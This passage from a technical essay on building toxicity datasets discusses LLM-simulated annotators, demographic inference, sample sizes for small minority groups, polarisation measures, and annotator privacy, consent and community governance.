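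A tenfold difference in cost is realistic only for small groups. For a session of 24 comments, Duan and colleagues paid $1.20 for direct labelling and $1.60 for guessing. If screening costs 20 cents a person, as in the earlier example, a direct annotator costs ten times as much as a guesser when the group makes up about 1.4% of the pool. Keeping each annotator for several sessions would spread the screening cost and favour direct labels again.

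### When models guess better than people

Language models can answer the same question. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) reused the 120 comments and added opinions and guesses from 97 non-binary people. They tested models from several families, including GPT-5.1 and the open GPT-OSS 120B. The models received the same definitions of toxicity as the people and replied with a percentage.

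For women, men and non-binary people alike, one estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than one person's guess. For women, it was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels. Amin and colleagues explain this by splitting the expected squared error of an average of *k* guesses into three parts:

*b*² + *γV* + (1 − *γ*)*V*/*k*

Here *b* is the bias that the guessers share, *V* is how much individual guesses vary, and *γ* is the correlation between their errors. Only the last part shrinks as the builder collects more guesses. A model gives nearly the same answer every time, so its *V* is close to zero and its error is almost entirely bias. If it is always 20 points too high, its squared error is 0.04. For a comment that 60% of women find toxic, a builder would need six women's labels to match that (0.24/6 = 0.04), and more than six would be better than the model.

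The models therefore did best when the group was large, when the builder could afford only a few direct labels, or when the alternative was to ask people outside the group. Their advantage shrank for rarer and more narrowly defined groups. On the DICES chatbot conversations, GPT-OSS 120B was generally less accurate for less common ethnic groups. In another comparison, all 16 models did worse for college-educated Black or Latino women than for college-educated people as a whole. However, several models estimated the views of Gen Z men better than those of Gen Z in general.

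A model can also have a low average error without capturing how groups differ, since giving the same sensible percentage for every group scores well if groups mostly agree. Amin and colleagues therefore measured how well estimates tracked the difference between two groups across comments. For women and men, the best models did about as well as people. For men and non-binary people, the correlation was 0.31 for people guessing their own group's view, compared with 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 32B and 0.07 for Qwen3 32B. GPT-5.1 came close to people only when it did little or moderate reasoning before answering.

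More reasoning often made estimates worse, because the models began judging the comment themselves instead of predicting what people would say. For a comment that included the words "MEN ARE TRASH", Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the target and predicted that 42% of them would find it toxic, but 89% did.

The 120 comments attack women or men, so these results don't cover how non-binary annotators judge attacks on non-binary people. Those judgments matter most for protecting that minority, and models may be better or worse at predicting them.

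### Inferring identity from dialect, names or profiles

The builder of a toxicity detector could guess the identity of real people who never stated it, instead of simulating annotators. A platform might infer from one user's name that they are Muslim, or from another's writing style that they are Black, and then compare the detector's errors between groups.

When a group is small, even an accurate method of guessing demographics is usually wrong when it labels someone as a member. Suppose 4.5% of users are Muslim, and a method based on names correctly classifies 90% of Muslims and 90% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 users, it correctly labels 405 of the 450 Muslims but also labels 955 other people as Muslim, so only about 30% of the people it labels as Muslim are Muslim.

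Such errors make unequal treatment look smaller than it is. If the detector wrongly removes 10% of Muslims' harmless comments and 2% of other people's, the true gap is 8 percentage points. With these inferred labels, the platform would measure about 4.4% for people labelled Muslim and 2.0% for everyone else, a gap of about 2.4 points.

Dialect can produce the opposite mistake. Suppose Black users write half of their harmless comments in African American English, and a detector wrongly flags 10% of those but 2% of all others. Its false positive rate for Black users is 6%, but a tester who infers race only from dialect would report 10%, because they would attribute Black users' other comments to other groups. Profiles also give a selective sample, because people who state their religion or sexuality online may write differently from those who keep it private, and attract different replies.

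Dialect is a sound basis for testing how a detector treats the dialect itself, and the test doesn't require recording any author's race. In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, GPT-4 and Llama 3 labelled seven hate speech datasets, and the researchers tested the resulting classifiers on tweets in African American English and standard American English.

Inferring people's demographics can also harm them directly. If a list of users whom a platform believes to be gay leaked, the people on it could face blackmail, violence or prosecution, even if the platform had misclassified them. People who don't know about the list cannot consent to it, correct it or ask to be removed. Asking annotators to describe themselves avoids most of these problems, and they can decline to answer.

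### Checking substitutes against missing people

Testing whether simulated Muslim annotators answer like real ones requires asking real Muslims. The test is therefore weakest for the groups with the fewest annotators, where dataset builders most want a substitute.

The studies of substitutes also had too few annotators from some groups. Piot and Parapar left out non-binary annotators for this reason, and their comparison of religions covered only Christians and atheists. Occhipinti and colleagues dropped Hispanic, Native American and non-binary annotators for the same reason. In their offensiveness data, Black annotators supplied only about one rating per comment, so the result is informative as an average over 1,500 comments but of little use for judging any one comment.

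Small groups also make a substitute's accuracy harder to measure. For each comment, Amin and colleagues had labels from about 55 women but only 15 non-binary people. If 60% of a group finds a comment toxic, a perfect estimate would typically appear wrong by about 7 points when checked against 55 people and by 13 against 15. Amin and colleagues found slightly larger errors for non-binary people and suggest this is because models have seen less text by them. The smaller panel could account for some of the difference.

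The circularity is only partial, because a builder can check a substitute's average bias without collecting many labels for every comment. If 400 group members each label a different comment, the margin of error on the average bias is about 5 points. A builder who could collect those labels might then use the substitute on 100,000 comments. One analysis of Kumar's data had 31 labels from transgender annotators, which would give a margin of about 17 points.

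Even the larger check, which would reveal that a model underestimates Muslims' objections in general, could miss a failure on one coded insult that appears in three of the 400 comments. It would also go out of date as slang changes. Results for women cannot show how well a model performs for other groups, since models' errors vary from group to group. Old public datasets cannot reliably show this either, because a model may have seen their labels in training.

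### Defensible uses

Substitutes, like trained models of group judgments, are safest when used to choose which comments real annotators should see. The builder should add some randomly chosen comments, because a model that can't detect a coded insult will never select it.

It is also reasonable to use language models to label what a comment contains, provided that people check a sample. *Attribute-Based Diagnosis of LLM Alignment With Hate Speech Annotations* reports that Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 closely followed people's ratings of explicit features such as insult and humiliation, but that their ratings of respect, sentiment and hate speech ran opposite to people's. The reversal was so consistent that the models may have misread the direction of the scales. Even so, a detector trained on those labels unchecked would have learned to flag harmless comments and pass hateful ones.

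For a large group such as women, a model's estimate of how many would object can supplement a small number of labels from members of the group. Duan et al. and Amin et al. both present their methods as a complement to asking the group, not a replacement. Amin et al. add that people affected by a decision may have a right to take part in it even if a model would predict their views more accurately.

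No substitute should label the data used to test how well a detector protects a minority, because simulated annotators may miss the same insults as the detector.

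## Recruiting enough annotators from small groups

How many members of a small group a builder has to recruit depends on what their labels are for.

### What "representative" can mean

Suppose a builder can pay 300 people to judge the comment about the Muslim councillor, in a country where 4.5% of the population is Muslim. All three panels in the table are representative in some sense, but each is suited to a different question. The margin of error applies to the estimated share of Muslims who find the comment toxic, assuming the true share is about half.

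| Panel | Muslims | Others | Question it answers | Margin of error for Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the population | 14 | 286 | How much of the public finds the comment toxic? | 26 points |
| Equal groups | 150 | 150 | Do Muslims and others judge it differently? | 8 points |
| Target group only | 300 | 0 | Do the people it attacks find it toxic? | 6 points |

The all-Muslim panel gives the most precise estimate of Muslims' views, but without outgroup annotators the builder can't identify harm that the outgroup misses or amplifies. *ModelCitizens* avoids this problem by assigning equal numbers of ingroup and outgroup annotators to every post.

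Röttger and colleagues advise dataset builders who collect opinions to decide first whose opinions they want. They estimate that capturing the spread of beliefs about each comment takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators from the chosen population. Díaz and colleagues suggest documenting the choice, including which perspectives the builders sought and whether any would have been harmful to include.

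### How many people a comparison takes

Suppose 60% of Muslims and 40% of other people would call a comment toxic. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level, a builder needs this many people from each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94.1

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Rounded up, the answer is 95 Muslim annotators and 95 others. A dataset builder who recruited without regard to religion would need about 2,100 annotators to get 95 Muslims.

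Detecting smaller gaps requires far more people, such as 389 per group for a difference between 55% and 45%. The number also depends on how much people within each group disagree, so detecting a difference between 90% and 70% requires only 59 per group. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) gives the same rule of thumb, that tasks with more disagreement need larger samples, and adds that most annotation tasks with a reported sample size had too few people.

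Hiring more annotators from outside the group, who are easier to find, helps only up to a point. The builder still needs at least 48 Muslims to detect the gap between 60% and 40%, no matter how many non-Muslims judge the comment.

Few builders can afford 190 labels on each of thousands of comments, so researchers usually pool comments and test whether groups differ on average. If each annotator labels *m* comments, the number of people needed per group falls to roughly:

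94.1 × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] / *m*

Here ρ is the correlation between one person's labels on different comments, which is high if some people are consistently stricter than others. If ρ is 0.1, the builder needs 14 people per group when each labels 20 comments, and 11 when each labels 100. Having each person label more comments cannot reduce the number below ten, because it doesn't average out the differences between people. These figures are somewhat optimistic for such small groups.

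Pooling also hides which comments the groups disagree about. If Muslims object more than others to coded insults but less to familiar jokes, the average gap may be zero. The disagreements between Goyal's pools largely cancelled out in a similar way. Testing each comment separately would reveal such differences, but it would also produce false positives. At the 5% significance level, about 50 out of 1,000 comments on which the groups agree would show a significant difference by chance.

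### Measuring polarisation with nDFU and apunim

A compromise is to measure how split annotators are on each comment and then average the results. *Quantifying and Attributing Polarization to Annotator Groups* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026), a revised version of an earlier study, does this with two measures.

The first, nDFU (normalised distance from unimodality), is calculated from a bar chart of how many annotators chose each rating. If opinion clusters around one rating, the bars never get taller as one moves outward from the tallest. nDFU is the largest outward increase between neighbouring bars, divided by the tallest bar's height. If four annotators rate a comment 1 out of 5 and two rate it 5, the largest increase is from 0 to 2 and the tallest bar is 4, so nDFU is 0.5. If the last two annotators had chosen 2 instead of 5, nDFU would be 0.

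The other measure, apunim, compares polarisation within a demographic group with polarisation within random groups of the same size:

apunim = (*P*(group) − *P*(random)) / (1 − *P*(random))

*P*(group) is the average nDFU of the group's ratings across comments, and *P*(random) is the average for randomly assembled groups. The analysis included only comments that had an overall nDFU above 0.2 and annotators from more than one group.

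Suppose four Muslims all rate a comment 5 and four other people all rate it 1. Both groups are unanimous, so *P*(group) is 0. Random groups of four usually contain both ratings, and their nDFU averages 0.67. Each group's apunim is therefore (0 − 0.67)/(1 − 0.67), or −2. If two of the Muslims had rated the comment 1, Muslims would be more divided than a random group, and their apunim would be +1.

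By this formula, a negative value means that a group is unusually united, and a positive value means that it is unusually divided. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos interpret the signs the other way round and give −1 as the lowest possible value. But in the *Usage Examples* for their own software, apunim, two groups that agree internally but oppose each other get values of −1.35 and −1.78, which supports the formula.

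This reverses some of the study's conclusions. One of them is that very religious annotators in Kumar's data agree among themselves but disagree with everyone else. By the formula, annotators who considered religion very important were slightly more divided than random groups (+0.049), and those who did not consider it important were more united (−0.080).

The researchers' main conclusion is that ethnicity is the most consistent source of polarisation. This means only that at least one ethnic group's score differed from chance in every dataset, whether the score was positive or negative. The sign can change between datasets, as it did for African American annotators, who scored −0.043 in one DICES dataset and +0.091 in the other.

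Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also report "inherent" polarisation, which they say no grouping of annotators explains. That claim is too strong, since nobody can test every trait. The polarisation may come from the task, the instructions or chance. *P*(random) is a poor measure of it, because it was 0.67 in the example where religion explained the whole split. Still, members of the same group clearly disagree, as Orlikowski and colleagues found by other means. An earlier method attributed a split to gender, for example, only if the men all agreed with each other and so did the women, which almost never happens in real data.

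Calculating polarisation for each comment first keeps opposite effects from cancelling out. Suppose all the Muslim annotators rate a coded insult 5 and a joke 1, while everyone else does the reverse. If a researcher merged the ratings of both comments, both groups would look the same, evenly split between 1 and 5. Apunim is still −2 when calculated comment by comment. However, apunim doesn't show which group gave the higher rating, so researchers can't use it to distinguish missed harm from amplified harm.

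### Whether 20 annotators per comment are enough

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos's estimates barely improved beyond 20 annotators per comment, but this finding comes from DICES alone, because the other datasets have only five or six labels per comment. Their paper gives conflicting figures for DICES, partly because it counts each rating as a separate comment, so the figures below come from the DICES researchers. Most DICES conversations caused little polarisation, probably because developers had already trained the chatbots to avoid racist remarks. Abuse written by people might require more annotators.

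Twenty annotators drawn at random from a pool that is 4.5% Muslim would include no Muslims 40% of the time, and at least two only 23% of the time. Measuring how divided Muslims are about a comment requires at least two of them. A dataset builder interested in Muslims' views should therefore aim for 20 Muslim annotators.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, reach a similar conclusion from simulated data. Their statistical model estimates how careless each annotator is and what each group thinks of each item. With five labels per item, it recovered a minority's views with 92% accuracy when the minority made up 30% of the annotator pool. When the minority made up 10%, it needed more than 15 labels per item to do as well. The researchers recommend getting enough labels from each group rather than just buying more labels overall. Real groups would need more labels than the simulated ones,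 because the simulation assumed that careful members of a group always agree.

Comparing two detectors can also require many annotators. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even five to ten labels per item are too few for many common measures. With a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 labels on each of a few items can give more reliable results than fewer labels on more items.

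In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) then accounted for the same people labeling many items. In their simulations with Kumar's data, this raised the number of labels needed to compare two models' accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) gives the opposite advice, recommending that the budget go toward more items. In its tests, one rating on each document gave more stable results than two ratings on half as many documents. Those tests compared only one rating with two, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. Pandita and colleagues found that one label per comment was best for measuring accuracy on Kumar's data, but 10 to 40 were best for most measures that compare the full spread of ratings, which a builder needs to find a minority's dissent.

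### Many annotators or many comments

DICES and IndoToxic2024, an Indonesian hate speech dataset, represent opposite ways to spend a budget.

| | DICES-350 | IndoToxic2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 350 chatbot conversations | 43,692 entries, mostly from social media |
| Annotators | 123 | 19 |
| Who labelled what | Everyone labelled everything | About 2,300 entries each on average |
| Recruitment | Balanced by age and ethnicity | Communities proposed their own annotators |

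In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) aimed to recruit ten Americans from each of 12 combinations of age and ethnicity to annotate DICES-350. They later excluded 19 annotators for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 included 21 to 25 people from each of the four planned ethnic groups and 13 multiracial people. The age groups were less even, with 49 annotators from Generation Z and 27 or 28 in each older group. In the larger set, DICES-990, each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 people in India and the United States.

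Everyone in DICES-350 judged the same conversations, so differences between groups can't come from seeing different material. But even this dataset has too few annotators to compare groups on a single conversation. If 60% of Black people and 40% of white people found a conversation unsafe, comparing the dataset's 23 Black and 25 white annotators would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the difference.

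For *IndoToxic2024*, Susanto, Wijanarko and colleagues (2024) first held a discussion with representatives of groups that had faced hate speech in earlier elections, including disabled people, LGBTQ people, Chinese Indonesians, Christians, and two Muslim minorities, Shia and Ahmadiyya. Each group then proposed annotators. In the first main batch of 1,000 texts, half the texts mentioned the annotator's own group. For Shia and Ahmadiyya annotators, the share was 39%, because there were fewer texts about those groups.

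This design produces many ingroup labels from very few people. The dataset has only one LGBTQ annotator, so nobody can separate that person's views from those of LGBTQ Indonesians in general. Larger groups have the same problem to a lesser degree. Men labelled 19.3% of their texts toxic and women 13%, but with only six men, one or two strict annotators could account for much of the gap.

Susanto and colleagues also tested whether demographic information helps models predict the labels. They fine-tuned IndoBERTweet, a language model for Indonesian, with different information added to each text:

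| Information given to the model | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.718 |
| Text and annotator's traits | 0.672 |
| Text and topic | 0.755 |
| Text, topic and annotator's traits | 0.709 |

The researchers think the annotators' traits hurt the model because they split the data, leaving too few examples of each kind of annotator. Ahmadiyya annotators, for example, supplied only 346 labels. The "topic", which was the group that a text mentioned, helped the model more. The researchers identified it by keywords, which requires no personal information about annotators.

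The researchers did not fine-tune GPT-3.5-turbo. It scored 0.627 without demographic information and improved whenever they added some. They suggest that it had already learned about cultural differences from its training data. GPT-3.5-turbo is long obsolete, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

A builder with a limited budget could combine the two designs by having a few community members label many comments for training and dozens label a smaller set for testing.

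### Quotas, oversampling and weights

A quota reserves a set number of places for each group. Xu and colleagues recruited 594 Americans to rate excerpts from medical conversations, aiming for about a quarter each of Black, white, Asian and other annotators. Four people rated each excerpt. Random assignment from such a pool would give only about 9% of excerpts one annotator from every group, so dataset builders also need a rule for who labels which item.

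Oversampling a small group means giving it a larger share of the sample than it has of the population. The builder can still estimate public opinion by giving its members less weight. *Optimal Representative Sample Weighting* (2020) calls weighted data representative if chosen averages match known figures for the population. In the simplest method, each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If a sample is 70% women and the population is 50% women, each woman counts as 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71 people, and each man as about 1.67.

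Suppose the builder with 300 places recruits 100 Muslims and 200 others. After weighting, the estimate of public opinion is about as precise as one from 218 randomly chosen people, but the margin of error for Muslims' views falls from 26 percentage points to 10.

Weighting is much less useful if the small group is underrepresented. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) simulated a population split equally between people more likely and people less likely to find tweets offensive. Their unbalanced dataset had three labels per tweet from the more sensitive half and six from the other, so they duplicated the three to make six. A model trained on the result estimated the share of people who would find a tweet offensive about as well as one trained on balanced data. Its F1 score barely changed, and the method did not help with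 hate speech overall, although it did on ambiguous tweets.

Duplicating the labels of three annotators does not add anyone else's opinion. Weighting labels to match the population would also leave Muslims with 4.5% of the vote, so a builder who wants to protect them should measure their views separately. Calculating the weights requires population figures, which may not exist for groups that a census does not count.

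### People with several minority identities

A panel with quotas of 50 Muslims and 50 gay people may include no gay Muslims. Aroyo and colleagues set quotas for combinations of age and ethnicity, but after exclusions their 12 combinations had fewer than eight people each on average. Splitting each combination by one more yes-or-no trait would have left an average of fewer than four people in each. If 4.5% of a pool is Muslim, 5% is gay or bisexual and the two traits are unrelated, researchers would have to screen about 42,000 people to find 95 who are both.

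Statistical models can reduce the number of annotators needed by sharing information between annotators, which Xu and Jurgens call partial pooling. An estimate for gay Muslims could start from the views of Muslims and of gay people, then rely more on gay Muslims' own labels as these accumulate. The method is least reliable for an insult that only gay Muslims would recognise, because the larger groups' labels would not reflect it.

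Recording several of the annotators' traits can also explain surprising agreement between them. In IndoToxic2024, women and men agreed with each other about as much as they agreed with others of their own gender. Susanto and colleagues found that a woman and a man who agreed closely were both disabled and Christian.

### Beyond crowd platforms and the United States

*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* points out that workers on crowd platforms do not represent even the regions they live in. Survey companies are an alternative. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a study of public opinion in Switzerland, researchers set quotas for age, gender and language region, and a survey company then weighted the answers by those traits as well as by education and political orientation. A dataset builder could recruit annotators the same way, but would have to oversample small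 minorities.

International datasets also need to oversample minorities. D3CODE has 4,309 annotators from 21 countries, an average of about 205 per country. That may be enough to compare countries, but a minority that makes up 4.5% of a country's sample would have only about nine annotators.

Community organisations can reach people whom platforms and survey companies miss, but working with them takes more preparation. Susanto and colleagues held three training sessions, covering 449 texts, before their annotators agreed closely enough. They paid 1.5 million rupiah per 1,000 texts, when the average monthly wage in Indonesia was 3.5 million.

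The annotators an organisation proposes may be advocates who know the vocabulary of abuse better than most members of their community. This makes them good at finding coded insults, but their labels may be a poor estimate of how many ordinary members would object to a comment. To check, a dataset builder could recruit other members another way and have them label a sample of the same comments.

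## Consent, privacy and protection for annotators

Annotators can still be identified from a dataset that omits their names if it lists enough of their traits. Those from small groups are the easiest to identify, because few others in the pool share their ethnicity or religion.

### Identifying a nameless annotator

Suppose 20 people, four of them Muslim, label comments for a dataset. The builder publishes one row per person, with a code number, age band, ethnicity, religion, workplace, sexual orientation and all of that person's labels. A colleague of one annotator knows that she took part and tries to find her row by narrowing the search with one fact at a time.

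| What the colleague knows | Annotators who still fit |
|---|---|
| She took part | 20 |
| She is aged 25 to 34 | 8 |
| She is South Asian | 3 |
| She is Muslim | 2 |
| She works at the hospital | 1 |

None of these facts is a secret at work, but her sexual orientation may be. The colleague can now read it, along with her opinion of every comment in the dataset.

Four age bands, five ethnicities, five religions and three workplaces make 300 possible combinations. If 20 annotators were assigned combinations at random, each would have a 94% chance of being the only one with theirs. Real pools are not evenly mixed, so several white Christians of similar age might share a combination while most minority annotators were the only ones with theirs.

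A common test for this risk is k-anonymity. A dataset is k-anonymous if each combination of traits that an outsider might already know is shared by at least *k* people in it. In the example, *k* is 1. If it were 5, the colleague could not narrow the search to fewer than five rows.

A dataset can pass this test and still reveal an annotator's judgements or identity. If all five rows have the same label for a comment, the colleague learns how the annotator judged it without knowing which row is hers. Her labels can also identify her. Five yes-or-no answers have 32 possible patterns, so in a pool of 20 annotators, someone who watched her judge five divisive comments might recognise her row without any demographic information.

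Researchers with few annotators often print a row of traits for each one in the paper. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) describe the 17 annotators of a dataset of Reddit comments in two tables. One gives each person's age band, gender, country, native language, political leaning, religion and sexuality. The other identifies them by the same codes and gives their experience of toxic language and their job or degree programme. Three people labelled the comments in each of the six languages, so a reader who knows that a particular student worked on one language has only three possible rows for that student.

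Schouten and colleagues wanted readers to be able to judge the annotators' possible biases, and they followed published recommendations for reporting them. But three people per language are too few to link labels to religion or sexuality, so listing each annotator's details separately adds little to what totals for the whole pool would have shown. The annotators shared these details at the researchers' request, but doing so did not in itself mean agreeing to their publication. The paper's ethics statement is a single sentence saying that the study did not need ethical approval.

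### Protecting individuals without losing the group

The simplest remedy is to use coarser categories. The builder in the example could replace the age bands with "under 35" and "35 or over" and leave out workplaces. But if *k* has to be 5, the builder can't list "Muslim" as a religion even after deleting every other column, because the pool has only four Muslims. Merging them with Hindus and Jews as "minority religions" might satisfy the test, but nobody could use the data to find comments that Muslims judge differently. If Muslims make up 4.5% of potential annotators, a random pool needs about 111 people to include five Muslims on average. Recruiting more members of a small group therefore protects their privacy and improves the estimates.

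Another remedy is to suppress small cells by withholding any count below a threshold. Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023), in *Queer In AI*, did this with a survey of 252 people in Queer in AI, an international organisation of queer AI researchers. They withheld the exact figure for any answer that fewer than four people gave, including three of the ethnicities. Suppression fails if readers can work out the missing number by subtraction. If a table of 20 annotators omits the count for one religion and the other counts add up to 19, the missing count is 1, so the builder must withhold a second count too. Readers of a survey report lose little when a "2" becomes "3 or fewer", but in a toxicity dataset the suppressed groups may be the ones the builder set out to protect.

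Adding random noise to protect privacy has a similar drawback, because it distorts results most for small groups. Suppose a dataset builder hides individual answers by randomly adding or subtracting two from the number of people in each group who found a comment toxic. This changes the result by one percentage point in a group of 200, but by 20 points in a group of 10. McCullough and Villeneuve (2025) wrote *Participatory and Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines* for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies, universities and campaign groups. They warn that privacy techniques can damage data about minorities more than other data, and they recommend interviews or focus groups for groups too small to analyse safely. These could show why a coded phrase is an insult, but not how many members of the group would object to it.

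Controlled access keeps the detail in a dataset but limits who sees it. Díaz and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary toxicity dataset, for which applicants state their affiliation, contact details and purpose. The builders decide case by case, paying particular attention to projects that would model demographics. This review delays research and may exclude a community group without a university affiliation. The builder also has little control over a copy once someone has downloaded it. Wang and colleagues list several builders who do not release their data at all for fear of misuse.

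For many purposes, researchers don't need individual profiles. *ModelCitizens* records only whether an annotator belongs to the target group, and Goyal and colleagues published every rating under one of three annotator pools. This is enough to find missed and amplified harm, but not to check later whether younger and older Muslims disagree. Even so, if an annotator keeps the same code across comments about Muslims, women and gay people, the three yes-or-no answers about group membership reveal much of their profile. The dataset's builder can prevent this by giving each annotator a new code for each target group, but researchers then can't tell whether someone is strict about everything or only about one group.

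For a public dataset, the best compromise is usually to release group membership with separate codes. Dataset builders with a good reason to collect fuller profiles can keep them under controlled access.

### What annotators agree to

Under European law, builders who rely on consent to process data about religion or sexuality need explicit consent, but even explicit consent can be inadequate. McCullough and Villeneuve recommend asking people to opt in for a stated purpose and a limited time, and letting them change their minds. Their guidelines concern companies that collect people's data to test systems for bias. The same principles suit annotators, although being paid complicates their consent.

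A Muslim annotator has at least four decisions to make: whether to label comments, whether to tell the dataset's builder her religion, whether to let the builder publish it with her labels, and whether to let other people reuse both. If the only option is a single "I agree" button, she must accept or refuse everything. McCullough and Villeneuve attribute this problem partly to data systems that cannot record consent to some uses and not others.

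Reuse is the hardest of the four to foresee. A Muslim annotator might be glad to help test a toxicity detector but object if a company used her labels to build simulated Muslims that replaced annotators like her. McCullough and Villeneuve give an example from American prisons. The US government developed a risk assessment tool to guide programmes that help prisoners avoid reoffending, then also used it in decisions about transferring inmates, with racially unequal results. A consent form should therefore specify the permitted uses and whether the builder will ask again before allowing a new one.

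Annotators should also be able to refuse to share demographic information without losing pay. This can't apply fully to a job open only to Muslims, since someone who won't state her religion won't get it. But the dataset builder can pay everyone for answering the screening questions, offer other work at the same rate to people who decline, and let those who have started refuse further questions or the publication of their information without losing pay.

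Without privacy protections, fear of disclosure will affect who takes part. Queer in AI helps people pay for graduate school applications. Ovalle and colleagues report that 10% of the 46 recipients who answered a survey about the scheme mentioned fear of outing themselves as a problem with the fee waivers that universities offer. That is only about five people, but it suggests that some people who need money would rather go without it than disclose their sexuality. McCullough and Villeneuve warn that groups harmed by past data collection may consent less often, and recommend finding out why instead of accepting a dataset without them.

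### Withdrawing after a model has learned

An annotator who withdraws consent before a dataset is released can ask the builder to delete her row. After release, other people have copies, and models may already have been trained on her labels. McCullough and Villeneuve accept that withdrawal has limits, but they want organisations, at a minimum, to leave the person out of all future datasets, analyses and training, and to explain at the start what can't be undone.

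Withdrawal can also defeat the purpose of the dataset. If the one Muslim who objected to the councillor comment withdraws, a four-to-one vote becomes unanimous. McCullough and Villeneuve suggest checking after each deletion whether the dataset is still representative, and collecting more data if it isn't.

Builders may have to choose between letting annotators withdraw their labels and keeping no record of who gave which label. In the imaginary dataset that Díaz and colleagues describe, the builders keep no such record, so they tell annotators beforehand that they won't be able to withdraw. A less drastic option is to keep the key that links names to codes until a fixed date, honour withdrawal requests until then, and destroy the key before releasing the dataset.

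The same example shows how easily a consent notice can mislead. The builders tell annotators that they have taken steps to prevent anyone from linking responses to demographic information. They then release every response with its annotator's demographics. The demographic categories are broad enough that nobody is unique, but an annotator who had read the notice would not expect the two to be released together.

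The example illustrates *CrowdWorkSheets*, a set of questions that Díaz and colleagues want builders to answer in writing. Several concern the treatment of annotators:

- What risks did the task pose, and did annotators know about them before they started?
- How much did the builder pay, and by what standard?
- Could annotators raise problems with the builder?
- Did they know how the builder would release the data, and will they hear about later changes?
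- Can they withdraw their labels?

The answers let outsiders compare projects, but a dataset builder can complete the form even if they answer "no" to the question about withdrawal. The questions would have more influence if conferences required answers, and Díaz and colleagues suggest changing submission and reviewing rules to encourage this.

### A worked protocol

The experiment by Goyal and colleagues comparing African American, LGBTQ and other annotators is a useful model because they describe their precautions. They hired an outside company to recruit the annotators, record their identities and place them in pools. The researchers received only labels with codes. They told annotators that identity determined their pool. They also asked the company to explain that this was a study, because annotators might otherwise have assumed that the labels were for an ordinary product.

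With this division, a leak from the researchers would expose labels but no names. A leak from the company would still expose a list of people and their identities, so the arrangement mostly shifts the risk to the company. Anyone building a dataset this way should set a date in the contract for deleting the list and forbid the company from offering it to other clients.

The company assured Goyal and colleagues that it paid at least the local minimum wage. This protects workers in the United States, where crowdworkers are usually independent contractors with no right to a minimum wage. Díaz and colleagues cite 2018 reports that the median worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk earned about $2 an hour. Their imaginary project pays $6.25 for 40 tweets that take up to 15 minutes, or $25 an hour. Crowdworkers in one survey spent 18 unpaid minutes, partly looking for tasks, for every hour of paid work,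 which would reduce $25 an hour to about $19. Partnership on AI's *Feedback on PAI’s Guidelines and Resources to Improve Conditions for Data Enrichment* lists paying more than the local living wage first among five recommendations for employers of data workers. The others include running a pilot and giving workers a regular way to communicate with the project.

Goyal and colleagues capped comments with high Perspective scores at 30% of the sample and gave the annotators a chatroom where they could discuss the task and find support. The cap offers limited protection. Fewer than 30% of the comments in this collection were toxic, even among those that mentioned gay people, so a random sample might have contained less abuse. The cap also misses many subtle insults, because Perspective gives them low scores, and members of the targeted group may be the first to recognise them. It limits the share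 of high-scoring comments but not the total, so someone who labels 1,000 comments from this sample reads about 300 of them.

Most papers report fewer precautions than these. In Wang and colleagues' review of 135 datasets, nine papers discussed the well-being of annotators, participants or researchers. Their measures included letting annotators leave at any time, offering mental health support, and holding briefings and regular check-ins. Eight papers discussed recruitment, mainly pay, and 14 reported that an ethics board had approved or exempted the work. Some teams may have taken precautions without describing them, and most of the newer papers at least mention ethics.

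### Who governs the data

Consent lets an individual annotator refuse, but some decisions affect a whole group, including people who never labelled anything. If a company uses Muslims' labels to justify a new moderation policy, that policy affects every Muslim on the site. McCullough and Villeneuve distinguish four degrees of participation in such decisions, from the project's team asking people for their views but deciding everything itself, to the people concerned making the decisions with advice from the team.

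In *What is the social benefit of hate speech detection research?* (2024), Wong reviewed 48 hate speech detection systems from publications dated 2016 to 2020. He found no evidence of accountability, such as ethics approval or design work with the people affected, for 46 of them. Only one project had created its system together with the targeted groups. Practice may have improved since then. For example, Indonesian community groups chose the annotators for IndoToxic2024.

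Queer in AI is a self-governing community of about 870 members in more than 47 countries. For its first two years it had a president and officers, but it gave up this structure because no single person can represent queer people, and prominent activists attract harassment. Members now organise mostly in channels that the whole community can read. Four of the 49 active channels are closed, and these are for personal information. When an event requires names, the organisers delete the names immediately afterwards. A community that oversees a dataset could also make its decisions openly while keeping personal records private.

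Communities also need to be able to say no. Ovalle and colleagues describe how a 2022 language technology conference in Abu Dhabi asked Queer in AI to approve its safety measures. Queer in AI refused, partly because it would not speak for all queer people. Its members call token consultation "participation washing" and question whether marginalised communities should work with companies that put profit before those communities' safety. A dataset builder could give a community organisation a veto over requests for controlled access, which would be harder to ignore than advice given at a meeting.

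Community governance remains largely untested for toxicity labels. Queer in AI organises researchers, not paid annotators, and Ovalle and colleagues admit that its most active organisers still have more power than other members. They list Masakhane, a grassroots network for African-language technology, among community organisations that have collectively built datasets and models, but do not describe how it governs its data. A community's leaders may also disagree with its members. An organisation that speaks for Muslims might veto research into how gay Muslims judge abuse, so dataset builders should consult more than one organisation.

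### Asking targets to read more abuse

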